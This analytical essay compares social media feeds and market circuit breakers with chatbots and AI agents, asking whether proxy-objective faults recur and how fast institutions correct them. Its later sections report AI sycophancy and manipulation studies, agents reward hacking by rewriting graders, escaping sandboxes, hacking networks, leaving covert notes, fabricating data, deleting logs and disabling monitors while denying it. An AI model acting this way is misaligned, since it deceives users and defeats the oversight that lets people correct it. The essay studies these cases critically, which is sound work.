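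Platformer calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather all cooperate than none, but each does better by not cooperating. That describes the platforms only if they would rather all have limits than none, perhaps because they care about teenagers or fear lawsuits. A company that only wants its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform loses from limits whether or not its competitors have them too, so competition isn't stopping it from adopting them. But once a court has imposed limits on Meta, Meta has good reason to want the same limits for everyone else.

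The settlement also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the extra money a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and found no precedent for it. A month later TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, and it will pay another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. These clauses could spread the limits quickly, but they also mean that companies being sued help write the rules for their whole industry and pay officials to adopt them.

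Even after all the present companies agree, industry-wide adoption under the settlement can lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend at least half an hour a day on it for four months. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because price bands apply to all of them at once.

### Why markets were faster

The flash crash happened at a known time, and the exchanges agreed on more than 20,000 trades to cancel. The harm from social media feeds is spread over years and millions of people, and researchers still disagree about its size. Experiments have found only small average improvements in mood when people leave Facebook or Instagram. Some of the delay in correcting feeds was therefore a normal response to this uncertainty.

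However, the platforms held much of the data that could have reduced the doubt. After the flash crash, the regulators who could change the rules also had the trading records, but outsiders studying feeds have had to rely on leaks, browser extensions and experiments that the companies agreed to.

The Meta settlement only partly improves this. An independent auditor will see the company's raw data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta will also give data to a new research foundation, but CyberInsider reports that the data will come only from users who consent. Teenagers who consent may differ from those in most trouble.

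A company with data showing that its system does harm may still be slow to fix it if others bear the loss. A trading firm's own software can ruin it, as Knight Capital's almost did, and exchanges lose business if investors stop trusting prices. Small investors also lost money in the 2010 flash crash, but powerful firms wanted the same repair. A social media platform, by contrast, gains viewing time when its feed makes a teenager sleep badly. Facebook took until 2020 to finish removing the extra weight on angry reactions, despite its own data scientists' findings. Lawsuits make the company bear some of the loss, and Meta settled less than ten days into a trial that had taken three years to arrange.

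Feeds are also harder to correct than trading systems. An exchange can pause trading in a share without deciding what the share is worth, but repairing a feed means deciding what people should see, which in the United States raises free speech questions. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers think Meta's concessions would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them.

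Cryptocurrency helps separate these explanations. The forced selling of October 2025 was as visible and as easy to date as the flash crash, and the exchanges involved had records of it. But they had no common circuit breaker, even though stock exchanges had got theirs 15 years earlier and cryptocurrency prices had collapsed in similar ways before. No single regulator could impose one on exchanges scattered across many countries. This is only one market, but it suggests that a visible loss leads to a quick repair only where someone has the authority to make it.

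### The campaign that kept people awake

Even a company that wants to reduce a harm can fail if it misjudges how its recommender will respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once they had received one of the videos, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day.

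The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the first group had received a reminder video, compared with 2.3% of the second. If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder video because of it, their late-night use rose by about 93%. Use of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking boost didn't cover, did not change. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, while the effect on total use faded after about six weeks.

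Luo and colleagues think the platform's campaign accidentally improved its recommender. Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data to correct the mistake. The boost showed them these videos, they kept watching, and the recommender adjusted. Afterwards it recommended more from categories popular with celebrity fans, such as gaming and anime. Users also watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category, which the researchers take as a sign of better matching.

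This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the recommendations, because the researchers didn't observe the recommender's internal updates. It also fits the lasting effect better than the rise in the first week, because someone who sees a favourite comedian at 2 a.m. may keep watching even if the recommender learns nothing. The measured changes in the feed were also small. During the campaign, gaming's share of recommendations rose from about 3.9% to 4.1%, and celebrity entertainment's rose from 2.03% to 2.06%. Most of the group never saw a reminder, so the changes were probably larger for those who did, but they still look modest beside a near-doubling of late-night use. Some of the change might have resulted from the extra viewing, if people watch more gaming videos at night. Luo and colleagues accept that the celebrities may also have strengthened some users' attachment to the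 platform.

The experiment shows that the campaign failed at its stated aim, but the researchers didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it doesn't show how much harm the campaign did.

The platform tried to reduce late-night use with a video reminding people to sleep, but its recommender treated the video like any other. The recommender was still optimizing for engagement, so whatever it learned from people's responses would help it keep them watching. A block from midnight to 6 a.m. is more robust, because the recommender can't show videos to someone who can't open the app. The settlement also requires prompts that interrupt teenagers during long sessions, which are more like the sleep reminders. Meta and its auditor would need to test for more than a week whether these prompts reduce use, because a shorter test would miss anything the recommender learns later.

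A time limit also doesn't stop the ranking from getting better at filling the permitted two hours. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, made a similar criticism in PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, comparing the limit to a daily ration of cigarettes. He wants Meta to address what its recommender shows teenagers, which would mean changing what the recommender is optimized for.

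### Whether ordinary institutions are enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for optimism about correction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but companies have to build products around it, and people and organizations have to change how they work. They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators demand evidence of safety first. This slow pace would give society time to notice problems and respond.

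They also argue that people can control AI without checking every decision or proving that a model has the right goals. Operators can limit a system's permissions, monitor and audit it, and design it to fail safely. Price bands are a good example. They let regulators stop shares from selling for a penny without having to understand every trading program's strategy.

The record of social media fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case less well. They expect AI's main dangers to include greater inequality, loss of social trust and damage to the free press. Like the harms people attribute to social media feeds, these are gradual and hard to measure, and they fall mostly on people other than the developer. If they are right that AI is a normal technology, institutions may handle its sudden accidents well and still take many years to address the dangers Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

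Other critics dispute the timetable. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that people already use AI in high-stakes work without waiting for institutions to approve it, and that AI could speed up its own development. According to Breeden, the length of software task that the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Price bands arrived 35 months after the flash crash. In that time, task length would grow 32-fold at the slower rate and about 430-fold at the faster. A rule that took three years to write would therefore apply to very different systems from those that prompted it, although task length doesn't measure danger. The first circuit breaker took only five weeks, in which task length would grow by about a fifth even at the faster rate.

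Speed is therefore a serious objection when a remedy takes years to design or agree on, but less so when regulators already have a simple way to slow or halt a system and the authority to use it. Neither record includes a system that acted to prevent its own correction, so neither is evidence of how institutions would cope with one.

Institutions can also learn from earlier delays. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have "5-7 years" to work out how to protect children.

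## Whether the same faults appeared in chatbots and AI agents

If feeds are evidence of a general problem with optimizing a proxy objective, more capable systems trained on similar signals should go wrong in similar ways. When Russell published his argument in 2019, hardly anyone used such systems. The prediction can now be checked against chatbots and AI agents. Developers train chatbots partly on what users approve of, and agents partly on automated checks of whether a task was completed. Like clicks, both signals stand in for something harder to measure.

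### A chatbot that flattered its users

The closest parallel to a social media feed is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within a week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of being honest or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

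In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, software rates them on several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals have different weights, much like the predicted likes and replies in X's formula. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

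In an invented example, someone tells the chatbot that they are about to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a quarter of the primary signal's weight, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825, but if the weights are equal, the gushing answer does, 1.5 to 1.3.

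OpenAI's checks before release were misleading. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But user approval is a poor way to detect that a model has learned to seek approval, just as click counts are a poor way to detect clickbait. No evaluation tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it.

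OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It finished releasing its GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This speed counts against the claim that such faults are slow to repair, but the conditions were favourable. One company controlled the model and still had the previous version, and users could see the flattery in their own conversations. Sycophancy also went against OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, so the update conflicted with what the developer wanted as well as what users wanted. Twitter, by contrast, gained viewing time from political tweets that its users didn't want.

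The episode fits the wrong-target claim well, but it wasn't an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should make flattery less rewarding if people come to regret it, though a longer horizon can also create an incentive to change what users want. Engineers could instead use people's reactions only to find faults, which avoids directly training the model to please people. OpenAI has described using AI models to search real conversations for signs that a chatbot has failed someone, even when that person hasn't noticed.

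### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme version of the same fault for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users.

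In four kinds of conversation, these users tended to reward harmful answers. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. It learned to agree with political views, however extreme, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

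Most real people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran a version in which only some of the users seeking support were easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

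Ordinary testing can easily miss harm this selective. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model behaves badly with 90% of them, then 1.8% of its conversations are harmful, and a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 16% chance of including no harmful ones. In the version of the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

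Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, even until they made up three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

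Most of this behaviour exploited weaknesses that users already had, as Gorman and Armstrong's simulated video recommender did. Training covered only one or two exchanges, so the model was close to a myopic optimizer. Only the conversations with users who were undecided about a choice rewarded delayed influence, because a user who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the model more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that this setup was unrealistic. They tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this result to unstable training. Their experiment therefore doesn't confirm that optimizing over a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

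The 2% figure was a choice, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users had been vulnerable in April 2025, that would have been 10 million people.

### Models tuned to win an audience

Williams and colleagues set up their simulated users to reward harmful answers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training for success produces similar faults when the audience just picks the message it prefers.

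The researchers used two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Each time, a model wrote two messages, and another AI model played 20 people who chose between them. The researchers then trained the first model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. A further AI model checked the messages for faults, such as claims about a product that its description didn't support. The table shows the share of messages with each fault before and after the version of training that included predicting the audience's thoughts.

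| Setting and fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

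Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie. The harm sounds larger in the paper's abstract, which reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation. That figure is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains from one model or training method with harms from another.

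The faults can't explain most of the success. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests, but the share that misrepresented the product rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misrepresentation had raised a pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would account for only 0.16 of the 5.9 points gained. By the same calculation, disinformation explains at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media. Unless the checks missed many false claims, the models mostly won by becoming more persuasive in other ways. A developer might be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the gain.

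When real people chose between product descriptions, they picked the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This suggests that persuasiveness learned from simulated customers carries over to real ones, but it doesn't show that the descriptions people preferred were the misleading ones.

### Agents that cheated on their tests

The most serious evidence from 2026 comes from AI agents, which can take many steps on a computer before a grader checks the result. Agents sometimes get a high rating in a way their developers didn't intend, for example by looking up the answer to a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is another case of the wrong-target fault.

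In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the tests as a primary cause. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run.

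Automated graders can reward misbehaviour by mistake. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct.

Agents in the hacking tests also had no good way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read that a published version of the grader also checked how an answer was obtained. OpenAI's own version didn't, so the extra break-ins gained them nothing. Unlike a feed, which optimizes the score its engineers give it, these agents were working towards a mistaken idea of how OpenAI would score them.

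OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents, but the agents found ways to leave one another messages, share discoveries and divide up the work. One agent held back from an action because it seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent told it to, while others refused to take part.

This incident partly supports the runaway claim, because the agents influenced one another and achieved more together than they could have alone. But they cooperated openly, in words, which neither the trading programs in the flash crash nor the simulated sellers did. The agents also all belonged to one company, so the incident is weak evidence about what happens when agents with different owners interact.

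### Reasoning that favoured the task

Anthropic's worst incidents involved agents working alone. The company examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It revised this explanation in September, partly because of experiments that restarted the models from points in the original record and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the setting was real made little difference to the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing the task.

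Williams and colleagues had seen something similar in their much smaller model, whose written reasoning consistently justified the answers that training had rewarded, usually on the grounds that harmful advice was good for the user. The similarity suggests a common cause, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more frequent during its training runs, so the rewards in those runs may not have directly encouraged it.

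Anthropic also mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but later found reasons to take part in it. Teaching a model the rules may therefore not be enough to make it follow them.

### False reports and disabled monitors

Feeds provided no early evidence of dishonesty about completed work, because a recommender doesn't report on what it has done. An agent usually does, and its user may rely on the report. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that invented earnings data it couldn't find, another that made up a source for an answer, and a third model that left notes for later runs about concealing mistakes. After the July break-ins, OpenAI found that some models had deleted or altered records of their actions, according to *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Insurance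 Journal, 2026).

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two more cases, both from October. One OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor and told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. A tendency to evade monitoring would be closer to resisting correction than anything seen in social media feeds.

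Anthropic, by contrast, found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For instance, Claude worked around data restrictions or submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

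### How common such behaviour is

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Lists of incidents like this one can't show how often agents misbehave, because they leave out the times when agents did as they were told.

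Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access. The search found no incident as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. Break-ins of this kind therefore seem to be very rare, though the search may have missed some cases and provides little evidence about lesser faults.

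The worst incidents at both companies also happened during hacking tests run without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems during such tests by a factor of more than 100. Neither company's record is therefore a good estimate of what an ordinary customer's agent would do.

OpenAI was slower to act on its agents' behaviour than on GPT-4o's flattery. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the alert that exposed the break-ins did not come until 19 July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers were the first to publicize about 17,000 posts, mostly by OpenAI's agents, on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October, most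 of which it did not discover or disclose until months after they happened.

These delays had different causes from the delay in correcting social media. OpenAI was slow to find the harm because it had not applied its best monitoring to the hacking tests, and the early warnings did not reach the people handling the security problem. It was not obviously slow to respond once it understood what had happened. It paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

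### How much feeds predicted

The wrong-target claim has the most support from chatbots and agents. Users' approval turned out to be a poor target for a chatbot, and some agents learned to satisfy graders by cheating. But someone who had never studied feeds could have predicted this reward hacking from an older example. OpenAI points out that about a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same rewards repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Reward hacking in modern agents is therefore strong evidence that poor proxies cause trouble, but only weak evidence that feeds are an especially good guide to AI.

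Feeds were more informative about how people and companies would respond to such signals. They showed that people often reward things that don't serve them, and that a company's own measurements can look good while this happens. Both happened with GPT-4o. The prediction that repair would be slow was wrong for GPT-4o and only partly right for agents. Neither the chatbot experiments nor the 2026 incidents show that a deployed system has learned to change what its users want over the long term, or that agents with different owners have set off a cascade like the flash crash.

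Feeds could not have shown early signs of the most alarming behaviour, including break-ins, false reports and disabled monitors. A recommender has no way to enter another company's network, however badly its engineers choose what it optimises for.

Researchers can now study directly how one capable system responds to a poor target, rather than using feeds as a substitute. They can restart an agent from the same point with different evidence, as Anthropic did, or measure whether cheating increases during training. Feeds still provide more than a decade of evidence about how a profitable system affects billions of people, which agents can't yet provide. The GPT-4o update, for example, lasted only a few days, too short to reveal slow effects.

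The direct evidence also depends heavily on what AI companies choose to release, and OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents is voluntary. Outsiders who studied Facebook faced a similar problem, but METR has had better access than most of them. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the July incident, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts and let employees share confidential information with it.

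## Where the comparison with general agents holds and where it fails

Chatbots and AI agents have repeated one fault of social media feeds, a poor proxy objective, and have shown other faults that no feed could have. How far the evidence from older systems applies to still more capable agents depends on which differences between the two matter. A difference can strengthen an analogy as well as weaken it, as the example of Antarctic microbes and Mars showed.

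The table compares general agents with the older systems on eight properties. "Worse" means the difference makes a fault known from the older systems more harmful in general agents, and "milder" means it makes the fault less harmful. A "separate problem" has no precedent in feeds or trading programs.

| Property | Feeds and trading programs | General agents | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
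| Source of the objective | People write it down | Training forms it | Separate problem |
| Planning horizon | Mostly short | Whole tasks, some of them long | Worse |
| Range of actions | Order items, or buy and sell | Most things a person can do on a computer | Worse |
| Knowledge of being tested | None | Sometimes | Separate problem |
| Ability to act against correction | None | Some | Separate problem |
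| Speed | Fractions of a second | Several times faster than people | Milder than in markets |
| Similar copies | One feed for all users; varied trading programs | Many copies of a few models | Worse for cascades, milder for repair |
| Undoing losses | Often possible for trades, rarely for social effects | Depends on the task | Worse where nobody can reverse the action |

### Objectives, horizons and actions

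Engineers write down what a feed optimizes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* calls social media algorithms "simple to understand", and X's list of weights supports that. If replies count for too much, an engineer can find their weight and lower it.

Agents also have a written target, but only during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers build the training reward from human labels, labels by other AI models and automatic checks. After training, the agent acts on its learned parameters, and nobody can read its goal from them. The reward may leave out something people want, as a feed's weights do. The model may also have learned to pursue something other than the reward, and feeds provide no evidence about that problem.

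Researchers can sometimes identify part of what a model has learned. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that a Qwen model had an internal signal associated with a task going badly. The signal distinguished runs that ended in cheating from honest failures about five turns before the cheating began. Strengthening the signal increased cheating, and weakening it reduced cheating. But when the researchers suppressed it strongly, the model stopped cheating because it no longer detected its own failures. Adjusting what a model has learned is much less precise than changing a weight in a formula.

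Agents also work over longer periods than most feed algorithms optimize for. Developers increasingly give them whole software projects, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research. Rewarding an agent at the end of a long task also reinforces earlier steps that brought no immediate reward, and both learned influence and learned collusion depend on such steps.

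However, the length of an agent's tasks doesn't determine how far ahead its training rewards it for planning. An agent trained on separate tasks may plan carefully within each one and gain nothing from what happens afterwards. An agent would have a feed's incentive to change people over months only if its reward depended on the same person's later behaviour, or if its developer kept the versions that people returned to most.

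General agents have a wider range of actions than recommender systems. A feed can raise its score only by choosing different posts, but an agent may be able to alter the software that grades it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model, replaced a grading program with one that always returned a perfect score. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that any answer matched the correct one. A feed that uses a misleading headline still gets real clicks, but o3's scores did not reflect the quality of its answers.

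Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a hypothetical case of a similar fault outside a test. A utility company has an agent maintain the software that runs its power grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. To do this, the agent needs only the ability to edit the code it was assigned to edit.

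### Tests and correction

A company can learn a lot from trying a new ranking on a few users, because the software works the same way for them as it would for everyone else. But a general agent may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and could then behave differently.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects, after removing the published solutions from the test environment. Nearly every model still searched the project's history for a solution, and some went on to search the rest of the disk. Some recognized that they were in a test and cheated anyway, so knowing about the test did not make them look better than they were here. But a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would pass, and no experiment on feeds could have prepared testers for that.

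Correcting an agent is also difficult because penalizing all the cheating that a monitor detects encourages cheating that the monitor misses. METR recommends repairing the scoring software instead. Platforms face a mild version of this problem when they penalize clickbait and publishers find new tricks, but an agent is both the system that developers are trying to correct and the one that adapts.

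An agent can also resist correction directly, as the agents that switched off their own monitors did. The factors that delayed the correction of feeds, such as profit and missing data, could all recur with agents, but feeds don't show how much longer correction takes when the system itself resists it.

### Speed, copies and losses

Agents are slow compared with trading programs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, whereas high-frequency trading programs react within milliseconds. If an agent took a minute to read and decide on each of the 22 trips round the loop in the earlier example, people would have 22 minutes to intervene, provided someone was watching. That extra time disappears if the agents write trading programs to react for them.

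Many agents are copies of the same few models, and *Breaking Bad* notes that developers now run them in large parallel swarms. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of mishandling some situation. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 will get it wrong. If all 1,000 respond identically, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that none will get it wrong and a 1% chance that all will.

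A fault in a feed also reaches all its users at once, so shared faults are not new. With agents, faulty copies may also act on one another's work. But a developer that runs all the copies can repair them at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It can't do this for a model that other people have downloaded.

Whether anyone can undo the damage depends mostly on the task. A programmer can restore deleted code from a backup, and an exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can make a patient's records private again once strangers have copied them. People can partly control this by giving agents reversible work until the agents have a better track record.

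### From a simple algorithm to an intelligent one

Russell ends his argument by asking readers to imagine what an intelligent algorithm could do, given what simple ones have already done. The comparison supports his concern only if the fault persists as systems become more capable and the harm from it grows.

Jha and colleagues distinguish harm caused by incompetence from harm caused by misdirected competence. A feed that keeps showing wedding dresses to someone who has just got divorced is incompetent, and a better model would fix this. But when a feed correctly predicts which insult will start an argument, its competence is misdirected, and better predictions might make the harm worse.

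In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens as agents become more capable. They trained agents in four simulated settings, using nine reward functions deliberately made slightly wrong. In one setting, an agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway and its slip road. It was supposed to shorten everyone's journey, but its reward was the cars' average speed. Smaller models let the car on the slip road join the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped it on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, so average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

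Five of the nine wrong rewards led to worse results by the true measure, and the other four did not. In four of the five harmful cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, so someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little warning. A more capable optimizer can therefore turn a tolerable proxy into a bad one, but it doesn't always do so.

Some evidence from modern coding agents appears to point the other way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined them. In a database project, for example, the visible tests might check searching and sorting separately, and the hidden ones would check both together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible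 tests. *SpecBench* treats the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. This difference was smaller for stronger models, but never zero.

Part of this difference is probably incompetence. An agent that can't make two features work together will fail the hidden tests even if it has tried honestly, so the improvement with capability may mainly reflect better programming skill. Other agents plainly cheated, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" just looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

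Project size also mattered. Among the worst tenth of runs, the difference in pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. This matters because people give stronger models larger jobs. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less on its tests, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. Two other studies make that explanation more plausible. Gui's models rarely cheated on easy problems, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that cheating rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested.

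Harm from cheating can grow even as cheating becomes rarer, if people raise the stakes faster than the rate of cheating falls. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and each case costs its user $100, an average of $10 per task. A better model cheats on only 1%, so people trust it with work where each case costs $10,000. The average loss is now $100 per task.

Marklund and colleagues offer a mathematical version of Russell's step. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, and ask how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability *s* and within the agent's reach with probability *p*. For the agent to end up with a safe outcome at least a fraction *v* of the time, the designer must supply at least

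(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))] bits.

The division by *p* is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. An objective that picks out one safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach that outcome, so the objective has to cover an enormous number of alternatives.

With invented values of 0.01 for *s*, 0.5 for *v* and one in a billion for *p*, the answer is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which would fit easily on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach a much more alarming conclusion because they assume that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and that an adequate objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real task.

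The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Human preferences are more regular than either version assumes. Someone who objects to a blackout in Lyon, for example, will almost certainly object to one in Lima. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which greater competence would make a wrong objective catastrophic, but does not show that real agents meet them.

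In the same theory, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities can be better than no agent. Marklund and colleagues describe the examples of reward hacking so far as mostly harmless. If the theory is right, we would expect this record just before things went wrong, but we would also expect it if nothing were going to go wrong.

### Understanding what people meant

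A sufficiently capable system might avoid the feeds' fault of optimizing for a poor measure of what people want. A modern language model would correctly infer that King Midas didn't want his dinner turned to gold. Feeds rely on clicks partly because they have no better measure, so a system that can infer what people want would remove one cause of the problem.

There is good evidence for this hope. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found problems and fixed them. METR found o3 cheating in only 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks, though METR may have missed some cases.

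But understanding an aim is different from adopting it. A car salesman who knows which car would suit a customer can use that knowledge to recommend it or to sell a more expensive one, and his commission strongly influences which he does. Training similarly influences whether a model that understands people well uses that understanding to give them what they want or to predict what a grader will accept.

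METR tested this difference directly. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, the researchers asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably judged that its cheating was acceptable. Telling it beforehand not to cheat had almost no effect on the task they tried. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR accepts that the model may have found the scenario contrived.

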